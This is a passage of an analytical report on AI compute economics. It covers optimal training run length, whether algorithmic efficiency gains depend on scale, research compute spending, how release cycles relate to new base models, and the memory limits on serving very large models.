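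The same applies if it uses the extra time to save chips. It can produce this year's model on 33,000 chips, but if next year's model takes five times as much compute, it will need about 167,000 chips for another 270-day run. Slow training reduces the number of chips needed for each model, but that number still has to grow just as fast.

Some observers expected training runs to stop getting longer before they reached Epoch AI's limit. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) predicted that runs might become slightly shorter because algorithms had begun to improve faster, especially for RL and reasoning models, so a developer would miss more improvements during a long run. Commercial pressure to release sooner would also favour shorter runs.

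### Changing a run after it has started

The formula treats a run as fixed on its first day. In practice, developers save copies of a partly trained model and can resume from them on different hardware or with different settings. If they can adopt every improvement made during the run, starting early is much less of a disadvantage.

Adding chips during a run is the easier part. In a 2022 essay, Epoch AI considered a developer whose budget was rising quickly. If the developer had to buy all its chips at the start, it would benefit from waiting for more money. Training compute was growing at a continuous rate of 1.31 per year, mostly because of higher spending, so the best run length was about nine months even without efficiency gains. But if the developer could add chips as the money came in, it could start early and still use the larger budget, so rising budgets would drop out of the formula.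 Epoch AI leaves them out of its newer analysis because it thinks developers can add chips during a run with some engineering effort.

Better hardware remains a reason to wait, because money spent on chips now can't be spent on better ones next year. New chips may also suit a different model. They can differ from the old ones in memory, connection speed and the number formats they handle well, so a developer who chose a model's size and shape for the old chips may not get the full benefit of the new ones.

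Changing methods partway through a training run is harder. A developer can adopt a better filter for the remaining training data, or improve post-training, without discarding the base model. But a new architecture may not be compatible with the parameters already trained, and even when it is, early choices can have lasting effects. OpenAI repeatedly changed the design and settings of OpenAI Five, its system for playing the video game Dota 2, during training. When it later trained a new agent from scratch with the final design, that agent needed only about 20% as much training. This is one case from a very different kind of AI, but it shows that a model updated many times during a run can need far more training than one that uses the final design from the beginning.

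Hardware also improves in jumps, but the formula assumes smooth growth. If the next chip is a year away, a developer that postpones its run by two months gets no better hardware. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most runs are too short to overlap with the release of a new chip, which it says happens every one to two years. Those runs involve almost no trade-off between length and hardware quality. Epoch AI does not expect jumps to change its conclusion much. The arithmetic above supports that, because removing hardware progress entirely lengthens the best run by only two and a half months if efficiency triples each year.

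### The formula and real training runs

The LessWrong post, written during a programme in which Epoch AI researchers mentored Harvard students, also tested the formula on data. Of 746 training runs taken from Epoch AI's datasets, only 95 had the necessary information. The longest of these lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. This ruled out the strictest version of the limit, 5.4 months, which combined progress in hardware and algorithms with rising budgets. The other versions allowed nine months or more.

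If developers were making the trade-off the formula describes, longer runs should tend to use chips with less computing power per dollar than shorter runs from the same year, because they had to start earlier. The author found no such relationship, except in 2016, for which there were only four runs. The average run used a chip that had been on the market for about two and a half years, and so got roughly half the computing power per dollar that the best available hardware would have given. The pattern was much the same among the longest and largest runs.

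Members of EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, told the author that hardware and software progress were too hard to predict to plan around. They also claimed that OpenAI had changed hardware in the middle of training GPT-4, which made the run longer, though this claim is second-hand.

The post concludes with more than 95% confidence that the formula doesn't describe how developers have chosen run length. The data support this well, at least up to 2023, but they don't show that very long runs are a good idea. Even if developers don't use the formula, it can still identify how to get the most compute for the money. Epoch AI had argued in 2022 that developers whose runs were close to the best length would produce the largest models, whether or not they had chosen that length deliberately. The data also come from a time when training was much cheaper, so using outdated chips cost less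 than it would now.

One of the post's criticisms is an argument against slow training. The formula assigns the full price of the chips to a single run, although a developer can use them for something else afterwards, so a short run on many chips is cheaper than the formula implies. If a developer could rent any number of chips for any length of time, it would do best to wait until the last moment and rent an enormous cluster. In practice, a run can't use an unlimited number of chips effectively, and nobody offers that many for rent. But a large company that always has other work for its chips still has less reason to stretch out its training than a company with a small cluster.

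The post suggested six months as a rough upper limit on the length of training runs before 2030. If Epoch AI's trend has held, typical frontier runs passed that length during 2026. Developers rarely publish run lengths for their newest models, so this is hard to check.

### When reinforcement learning can't go faster

RL on long tasks creates pressure in the opposite direction, because it can force a run to take a long time no matter how many chips the developer has. In pretraining, the text already exists, and the model can process millions of tokens in parallel before each update to its parameters. In RL, the model must first write its attempts, one token after another, before the developer can score them and update it. If every update waits for the previous one, the time needed is at least

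number of updates × time for one attempt

Suppose a model writes 100 tokens per second and the developer wants to make 5,000 updates in sequence. An attempt of 100,000 tokens takes about 17 minutes, so the updates take about 58 days. With attempts of a million tokens, they take about 19 months. Tasks that involve running software or waiting for test results take longer.

More chips allow more attempts at once, so each update has more data, but they do little to shorten a single attempt. Developers can reduce the time spent waiting by starting new attempts before the slowest ones finish. The model then learns partly from attempts made by an older version of itself, which can make training less reliable.

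Long attempts also teach the model little for the compute they use. As *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains, a score that only records success or failure provides at most one bit of information, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token if the attempt is longer than 10,000 tokens. Harder tasks can require far longer attempts. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 on tasks METR had developed, it allowed the model about 16 million tokens per task, input and output combined.

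One might therefore expect progress to slow as developers train models on longer tasks. Dwarkesh Patel offered a prize for the best explanation of why it hadn't. The software engineer Sean Goedecke offers three answers in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*

Goedecke first suggests that developers may be getting much more useful training out of the same hardware by fixing serious mistakes. He repeats a story that OpenAI's initial GPT-4 run summed many small values in a 16-bit number format, which can ruin the result when the sum becomes large. His second suggestion is that people find it hard to judge a model whose intelligence is close to their own, so progress may have slowed without their noticing. His third is that models can become much more useful through traits other than raw intelligence, such as persistence, a larger working memory or familiarity with software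 tools. He suspects that training on longer tasks made models less likely to give up, which would help explain why coding agents suddenly became more reliable in late 2025.

The first answer is plausible but almost impossible for outsiders to check, and a developer can fix any given mistake only once. The second is the least convincing, because the ECI and METR's time horizons do not depend on anyone's impression of intelligence, and neither shows a slowdown. The third fits the improvement in coding agents, but a developer would have to keep finding such traits for progress to continue at the same pace.

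Another explanation is that RL started at a small scale, so the first large increases added little to total training compute. Developers may also be able to train on shorter tasks than those the model will eventually perform, if newer models can do the compute extrapolation that Tillman describes. Neither explanation rules out a later slowdown.

If sequential updates come to determine how long training runs take, a large cluster will lose much of its speed advantage. In the example with million-token attempts, 5,000 updates take 19 months with either 100,000 or 33,000 chips, if the smaller cluster can run all the attempts for each update at once. In May 2025, Redwood Research considered it possible that RL on longer tasks would lengthen training runs for this reason, but did not expect this to happen soon.

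## Whether efficiency gains can be had without more compute

A developer that trains slowly misses the efficiency gains that others find during its run, but the size of those gains may depend on compute. Scale-dependent innovations save a larger fraction of compute in large runs than in small ones. If most of the gains come from such innovations, halting the growth of training runs would slow much of the progress usually credited to algorithms.

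### Replacing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 study of language models estimated for roughly the decade up to 2023. They replaced individual components of a small modern transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, with older versions and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction loss.

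| Component | What it does | Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Turns errors into parameter updates | SGD to AdamW | 1.87-fold |
| Normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range | Applied before attention instead of after | 1.87-fold |
| Position encoding | Tells the model the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44-fold |
| Activation function | Transforms intermediate results in each layer | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17-fold |
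| Learning-rate schedule | Sets how large the updates are at each stage of training | Several older schedules to newer ones | Under 1.05-fold |

Most of these gains are small, and they don't multiply when combined. Based on the separate results, reverting four components together should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.43, but it reduced it by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Testing one old component at a time therefore makes each newer one look more valuable than it is.

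The complete modern transformer needed 6.28 times less compute than an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated before transformers. Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for changes they had not tested: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 60-fold, which leaves a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

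### Two changes that pay off at scale

They found most of the missing gain by training LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and stores what it may need later in a fixed-size memory, while a transformer uses a mechanism called attention to look back directly at any earlier token. The transformer's advantage was the 6.3-fold already mentioned at about 1e15 FLOP, and 26-fold at 3e16 FLOP. It grew about fourfold while compute grew 30-fold, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied it by about 2.6.

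The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Two years later, DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with 100 times the compute should use 10 times as many of each. The two rules give similar results in runs of the size Kaplan's team tested, but the older rule wastes more and more compute as budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues derived the gain from switching to the newer rule from scaling laws and did not measure it.

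The table shows their extrapolation to the compute they assume for leading models in 2023 and 2025. The shares are on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of the gain | 2023 (1.3e22 FLOP) | 2025 (2e23 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer (sized by Kaplan's rule) | 725-fold | 846-fold |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | Nearly 10-fold |
| All scale-independent changes | 2.6-fold | 2.6-fold |
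| Total | 6,930-fold | 21,400-fold |
| Share from the two scale-dependent changes | 89% | 91% |

A 6,930-fold gain over the eleven years to 2023 works out to 2.23-fold a year. That is fairly close to the 2.83-fold a year implied by the 22,000-fold estimate, and better data or many small innovations could explain the difference. On this account, the field made two large discoveries and then gained more efficiency from them each year by training bigger models.

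Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* shows that most of the efficiency gain up to 2025 depends on growing training runs. With compute held at 1e18 FLOP, the gain shrinks from 21,400-fold to 155-fold, and efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Almost all of the remaining gain comes from one discovery, the transformer.

The share of scale-dependent changes could be higher still. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as 2-fold at every scale. Forethought cites two other studies, one estimating a 7-fold gain at 1e22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 1e20 FLOP. The two studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both find that it grows with compute.

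### How far the result can be stretched

Anson Ho discusses these experiments in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which also contains his estimate of tenfold yearly gains. He gives the scale-dependence argument considerable weight but doesn't want to rely too much on one paper. His main objection is that the paper draws its conclusions at 1e23 FLOP by extrapolating from much smaller runs. The largest transformer runs used about 1e18 FLOP, five orders of magnitude less, and the LSTM runs stayed below 1e17.

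A small error in the slope makes a large difference over that distance. Multiplying the measured 26-fold advantage at 3e16 FLOP by 2.6 for each tenfold increase in compute gives about 13,000-fold at 1e23. A factor of 2.2 would give about 4,400-fold, and a factor of 3 about 33,000-fold. Even 1e23 is far below the actual frontier, because the paper takes its compute figures from a trend line for notable models in general. Grok 4 used an estimated 2,500 times as much compute as that line gives for 2025.

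The slope also depends on how well the LSTMs were tuned. Gundlach and colleagues improved the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9 just by turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. They found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings may exist. Researchers similarly long thought that the SGD optimiser was much worse than Adam for transformers, until a study with different settings found only a small gap. But an earlier study of speech models also found that transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

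Ho's other objection is that the experiments don't cover data or post-training. Every model learned from the same web dataset, and the 3-fold figure for better data comes from the literature. If most recent efficiency gains come from data, as Millidge argues, experiments on architecture provide little evidence about them. Gains from data may also shrink with scale. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter the data.

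Gains from RL probably depend on scale. A model must succeed at a task at least occasionally before it can learn from its successes, and small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Forethought thinks the dependence is likely strong but knows of no conclusive evidence. An experiment to test this would be hard to design because RL comes after several other training stages that also affect the result.

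Scale dependence poorly explains the fastest catch-up estimates. These estimates hold the score fixed, so the compute that the old recipe would have needed to reach it stays the same, however large the newest runs become. Larger runs may have helped indirectly by producing stronger models to distil from, but developers whose own training runs are not growing evidently still get at least some efficiency gains.

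### Sorting innovations by how they scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) asks, as a policy question, whether language models would keep improving if access to computing hardware were frozen. The paper compares seven innovations with the methods they replaced. It calls an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at high compute but brings little benefit, or even does harm, at low compute.

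They sorted the innovations mainly by reading published results, then tested five of them on two small GPT-2-style models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In the table, a gain below 1 means the innovation increased the compute needed.

| Innovation | Class | Gain from published results | Gain measured at 50 million parameters | Gain measured at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
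| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention (each token looks back at only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model is used) | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
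| FlashAttention (moves data within the chip more efficiently) | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three independent innovations together | | | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The published gains are much larger for the compute-dependent innovations. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a summary by one of the study's authors, attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative effect to them. Their share is 86–89% when the published gains are multiplied together and measured on the logarithmic scale used for such shares elsewhere. This is close to Gundlach and colleagues' result, but the two results are not independent, because the transformer contributes a large part of both.

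The study's own measurements are less convincing. Sparse attention and multi-query attention did better on the larger model, but neither reached a gain of 1, so the published figures show no benefit from them. The reported gains also don't match the losses published beside them. On the larger model, both methods ended with a lower loss than the unmodified version, which by the study's definition should give a gain of at least 1. If the losses are correct, sparse attention went from harmful to helpful as the model grew, which fits the classification better than the reported gains do.

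The combined gain from the compute-independent innovations fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size, although their name suggests it should not depend on scale. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the runs stopped after 50,000 steps, while a full run takes about 600,000. But if the gain kept shrinking as models grew, these innovations would be worth little at the frontier.

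Sanderson and colleagues conclude that restricting hardware would slow progress without stopping it. Compute-independent improvements would continue, but the largest advances would become harder to discover and test. One of their examples is DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train on H800 chips. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours on the more powerful H100 and performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3 or worse.

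The example shows that a developer can train a strong model on restricted hardware, but not that compute-independent methods were the reason. As Josephson points out, the innovations that helped DeepSeek most were compute-dependent. DeepSeek-V3's training run used roughly 3e24 FLOP, which was evidently enough for them to work. Compute-dependent methods require a large run, but it doesn't have to be larger than last year's. A developer whose compute is frozen at a high level can still benefit from new methods that work at that level, and loses only the further gains that more compute would have brought.

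### How often the yardstick is renewed

The contribution of growing compute to measured efficiency depends on which older recipe is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give an extreme example in which a series of transformers follows one modern recipe, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency rises by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, entirely because of the increase in scale. It doesn't rise at all compared with a transformer that lacks only the mixture-of-experts design, because the modern recipe's advantage over that transformer is assumed to be 2-fold at every scale.

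Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this problem is small for the figures that matter most. He accepts that past efficiency gains overstate what researchers could achieve with constant compute, but says this is because compute grows between when a method is discovered and when its benefit is measured. He guesses that AI companies compare each new recipe with a recent one, perhaps only months old, which leaves little time for compute to grow.

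Suppose a new method doubles efficiency at the scale of today's largest run, and its advantage grows by half with every tenfold increase in compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer that measures the gain on a later, larger run will find a larger gain.

| Time between discovery and measurement | Growth in compute | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.0-fold |
| 3 months | 1.5-fold | 2.1-fold |
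| 1 year | 5-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 5 years | 3,125-fold | 8.3-fold |

Only the 2-fold gain would be available at constant compute. A company that updates its baseline every three months overstates this gain slightly. After the update, the baseline recipe also includes the method, so any further growth in the method's advantage no longer looks like a new efficiency gain. The LSTM comparison is like the last row, but with an even older baseline.

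Davidson also uses invented numbers to show how a company could correct its figures. A company trains its 2025 model with 1e25 FLOP and its 2026 model with 3e25. It calculates that the 2025 recipe would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company works out how well the 2026 recipe performs with only 1e25 FLOP. If the 2025 recipe needs 2.5e25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the apparent gain remains.

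Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data for this kind of calculation, especially the older recipe's scaling curve and the newer recipe's performance at the older scale. Until they do, his conclusion depends on a guess about how companies measure progress internally. His conclusion also doesn't apply to the public estimates that reach back a decade, which Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain.

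Even with a new measure, past gains could mislead if constant compute made new methods harder to find. Forethought describes scale-dependent innovations as a series of pools that each open when training runs reach a certain size. Researchers who stay at one scale gradually exhaust the pools already open. More compute also makes good ideas easier to recognise. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it. However, the next pool could be richer or poorer than earlier ones, so past progress is a weak guide either way.

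### The compute used to find the gains

Even a method that works equally well at every scale must first be discovered, and that usually takes experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much AI companies spend on final training runs and how much on other research. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending on compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of training each company's released models and compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

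| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. It is unknown how much of it went into the search for better methods. The shares are also of spending, and chips tend to stand idle more often during research than during a final run, so final runs account for a larger share of the FLOP. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost is very uncertain. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, close to Z.ai's.

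Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, because they can see what has worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

Scale-dependent innovations make research more expensive because small tests can give the wrong answer. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Small tests can also make good ideas look bad. In the 50-million-parameter test, sparse attention nearly doubled the compute needed, and a researcher who stopped there would have rejected it. A company that spends nine times as much on other research as on its final run could afford at most nine full-scale tests. For the same money it could run 900 tests at a hundredth of the scale, but their results would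 be less reliable.

Researchers disagree about how large experiments need to be. Davidson argued before 2026 that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress had not slowed even as frontier-scale runs became rarer. Josephson replied that an experiment on hundreds of H100s now counts as small next to a frontier run, though it is large compared with what anyone could do a few years earlier. Both could be right if medium-sized experiments are enough, but those still take a lot of compute.

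Research also seems to be getting more expensive. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each further unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the one before. If that continues, a constant research budget would produce smaller and smaller gains. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute doesn't contradict this, because progress can speed up while compute grows steadily even if it would slow at constant compute.

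Leaving experiments out of training compute affects how credit for progress is divided between compute and efficiency. Suppose a developer uses the same training compute for this year's model as for last year's but doubles its spending on experiments, and finds a better recipe. The usual accounting credits the whole improvement to efficiency, while one that included research compute would credit part of it to compute. Both are valid. The usual accounting measures what a final run now needs, given everything already learned, and the broader one comes closer to measuring what it took to reach that point.

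A training run spread over a year on fewer chips keeps the full benefit of scale-dependent methods, because it uses the same total compute. Slowing down experiments does more to delay efficiency gains, because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. A developer that trains its final models slowly could therefore still need many chips for research to keep efficiency improving at the same pace.

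### Testing recent recipes at larger scale

Ho would like someone to repeat the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues with more compute, and to test better data and post-training. For the dispute about recent progress, the most useful comparison would be to take a good public recipe from 2023 and one from 2026, and train each on data from both years at 1e21, 1e22, 1e23 and 1e24 FLOP. If the newer recipe and data had the same advantage at every scale, recent gains would not depend on larger runs. If the advantage grew steadily with scale, the gains would depend partly on compute, and the slope would show how much.

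At 40% utilisation, a run of 1e24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, it would cost $1 million to $2 million. The whole experiment would cost roughly $5 million to $9 million, which is more than most academic groups can spend but very little for a frontier developer. Adding post-training would cost more and require benchmarks that neither recipe was designed for.

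The experiment would show how much the newer recipe depends on scale, but not how much compute researchers needed to find it. To learn that, one could give similar research teams different amounts of compute for the same period and compare their efficiency gains. Epoch AI's essay also suggests studying what happens to progress when researchers run short of compute. Large AI companies already divide compute among their research teams and could make such a comparison, but none appears to have published one.

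## How release cycles change what gets trained and what outsiders measure

A developer divides its compute partly according to how soon it needs something to release. The leading companies now release newly named models every few weeks or months but train new base models less often, so several releases may come from one pretraining run. This limits what a developer can change between releases and can mislead outsiders who try to work out where an improvement came from.

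### Named releases and new base models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Opus 4.8 came out just over a month after Opus 4.7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic raises $65 billion at record $965 billion valuation* (2026). *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) found that at least one major developer had released a new coding model every week for the previous three months.

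Base models are harder to track because companies seldom describe them. Google gives the clearest information. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* says that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, and the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says that the next version is based on Gemini 3 Pro. For OpenAI, outsiders have to rely on reporting and inference. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) thinks that GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5.1 probably all came from one pretraining run in late 2023 or early 2024.

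| Release | Date | Base model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Probably GPT-4o's | Inferred |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | New | Confirmed by Google |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Derived from Gemini 3 Pro | Confirmed by Google |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Unknown | None published |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | New, codenamed Spud | Reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Probably that of Claude Mythos Preview | Inferred |
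| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Probably new | Inferred |

Even when a developer confirms that one model is based on another, the relationship can be ambiguous. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) also describes that model as based on Gemini 3 Pro. Flash-Lite is fast, cheap and presumably much smaller, so Google may have distilled it from Gemini 3 Pro instead of training Pro's parameters further.

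Version numbers are a poor guide to whether two releases share a base model. Kan and colleagues note that Opus 4.7 divides text into tokens differently from Opus 4.6. Developers usually choose the tokenizer before pretraining, so Opus 4.7 may have a new base model even though its number suggests a minor update, although a developer can also adapt an existing model to a new tokenizer. Two names can also refer to the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms for Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2.

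A new base model isn't necessarily a larger one. The loss figures OpenAI published in November cover 13 base models since GPT-3.5, or about one every four months. Yet Kan and colleagues describe Spud as the company's first increase in pretraining scale since GPT-4.5, which came out 14 months earlier.

### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 broke this pattern because OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models and was short of time.

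Until about September 2024, most language models took about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that they let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer spends $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training to match a model that would previously have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. The tenfold estimate comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

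OpenAI used new post-training techniques to beat GPT-4.5 with less compute. According to Epoch AI, it didn't apply them to GPT-4.5 itself because post-training was not ready for that scale. Developers need many experiments to find out what works, and these take longer and cost more on a large model, because the model has to attempt every task. They also need good tasks and data, which take time to prepare. A shortage of experimental results, tasks and data would also have prevented OpenAI from post-training a smaller model enough to match GPT-4.5's total compute.

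OpenAI could have waited, but it faced pressure from competitors. Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at GPT-5. OpenAI may also have wanted a small model because it would be cheaper to run, though distilling a large model could also have lowered running costs.

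Chips were also in short supply. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated, according to Transformer, that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A training run of 1e27 FLOP, the next step in the old pattern, would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably occupied about half the stock for three months. He calculated that a 100-fold larger model every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold each year. One every three years requires 4.6-fold annual growth, which he considered ambitious but perhaps feasible.

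The claim that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 depends on an uncertain figure for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's low-precision estimate for GPT-4.5 is slightly below its central estimate for GPT-5, but the essay puts GPT-4.5's cost only slightly below Grok 4's, which would imply that GPT-4.5 used several times as much compute as GPT-5. The comparison also covers only final training runs. Epoch AI thinks the total compute used to develop GPT-5 was probably higher, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

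Epoch AI estimates that most other leading models of that period, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. Anthropic supported this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it told the academic Ethan Mollick that the model took less than 1e26 FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. In the same message, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Anthropic said that future models would be much bigger.

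### What is known about GPT-6 and Mythos

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. For the reasons given earlier, that pace could not continue for much more than a year without greatly raising total training compute. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips. Epoch AI acknowledged that shortages of data or RL tasks could make this forecast wrong.

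It was probably right. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI says Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) identifies the GPUs as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems. By the figures Nesov uses, each Blackwell GPU has a peak of about 5e15 FLOP/s in an 8-bit format. OpenAI has not disclosed the run's length or utilisation, but 90 days on 100,000 of these GPUs at 40% utilisation would total about 1.6e27 FLOP, or half that in a 16-bit format. Either figure exceeds the 3e26 often suggested for GPT-4.5.

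It is also unclear how much of the compute went into pretraining. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss Astra's architecture when asked whether Astra was a new pretraining run. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* mentions alignment improvements in the composition of Astra's pretraining data, which suggests a new base model, or at least additional pretraining. The number of GPUs used to train a model doesn't show how much compute went into pretraining. OpenAI and Nvidia had said that GPT-5.5 was trained on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, but according to Kan and colleagues, OpenAI used that cluster only for RL.

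Even less is known about Claude Mythos. Kan and colleagues say it came from a new pretraining run, and its preview cost about five times as much per token as Opus, which suggests a much larger model. Nesov guesses that its successor, Mythos 5, took about 1.3e27 FLOP. He bases this on the chips a leading company could have used, not on information about Mythos itself.

### What fits into a short cycle

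A developer that must release something every two months can add new RL tasks, improve its post-training data or let the model reason for longer, but it can't start and finish a large pretraining run in that time. Opus 4.7 is typical of what such a developer can release. Kan and colleagues noticed mostly feature changes, such as support for high-resolution images and a new reasoning effort setting. They also suspected that Anthropic had added more RL tasks that use screenshots, and they considered the overall improvement small.

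Data can quickly raise a model's score on a particular test. Kan and colleagues report that Google had a nine-figure budget in 2025 for questions like those in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions, and they credit it for Gemini 3 Pro's large improvement on that benchmark. A larger base model is likely to help with a wider range of tasks but takes far longer to develop. According to *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training*, an unsigned set of notes on a talk by OpenAI staff, the GPT-4.5 project began about two years before the launch, and most of that time went into planning and smaller test runs. A longer cycle gives developers time for this work and for a training run near the best length of roughly nine months.

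A company can also pretrain a large model while it updates the old one. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 while it developed and tested Mythos. OpenAI released Astra, the product of its largest training run, only 19 weeks after GPT-5.5. The length of the release cycle therefore matters mainly when chips are scarce. In early 2025, a run on 200,000 GPUs would have taken 40% of OpenAI's estimated stock. By the end of that year, 200,000 H100s would have been about 12% of OpenAI's capacity, which Epoch AI put at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s.

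The cases support a limited version of the argument. Pressure to release quickly probably delayed larger runs in 2025 but didn't prevent them in 2026. OpenAI's case doesn't clearly show whether slower releases lead to larger runs. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* notes that the company had been releasing models more slowly than its rivals before Astra. But Brockman agreed with his interviewer that early problems with Nvidia hardware had delayed very large models, and OpenAI had also held Astra back for safety testing.

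### Models too large to serve

A model that a company can train may still be too slow or expensive to offer to users. Nesov estimates the largest practical model size from the memory of the hardware that runs the model. To produce each token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, so a very large model must be spread over many chips. Within a single server or rack, fast connections let chips work on the same token in parallel. If the model doesn't fit in one server or rack, the developer can put successive parts on a chain of them, and each token has to pass through the whole chain.

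Nesov assumes that half the memory holds parameters and half holds the stored context of users' conversations. The time for one pass through the chain is then approximately

time per pass = T × (N + 1) / 2

N is the number of servers or racks, and T is the time needed to read all the memory in one of them. He sets a target of 80 tokens per second and assumes that guessing several tokens ahead makes the model three times as fast. Each pass can then take up to 37.5 milliseconds (3/80 of a second). For H100 servers, T is 20 milliseconds, so the chain can contain at most two of them. If each parameter takes half a byte, two servers with 640 GB each can hold about 1.3 trillion parameters. Two of Nvidia's newer GB200 racks, with about 14 TB each, can hold about 27 trillion.

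The table compares these limits with the model size that would best use the available pretraining compute, for mixture-of-experts models that use an eighth of their parameters per token.

| Year of model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Best size (parameters) | Largest practical size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
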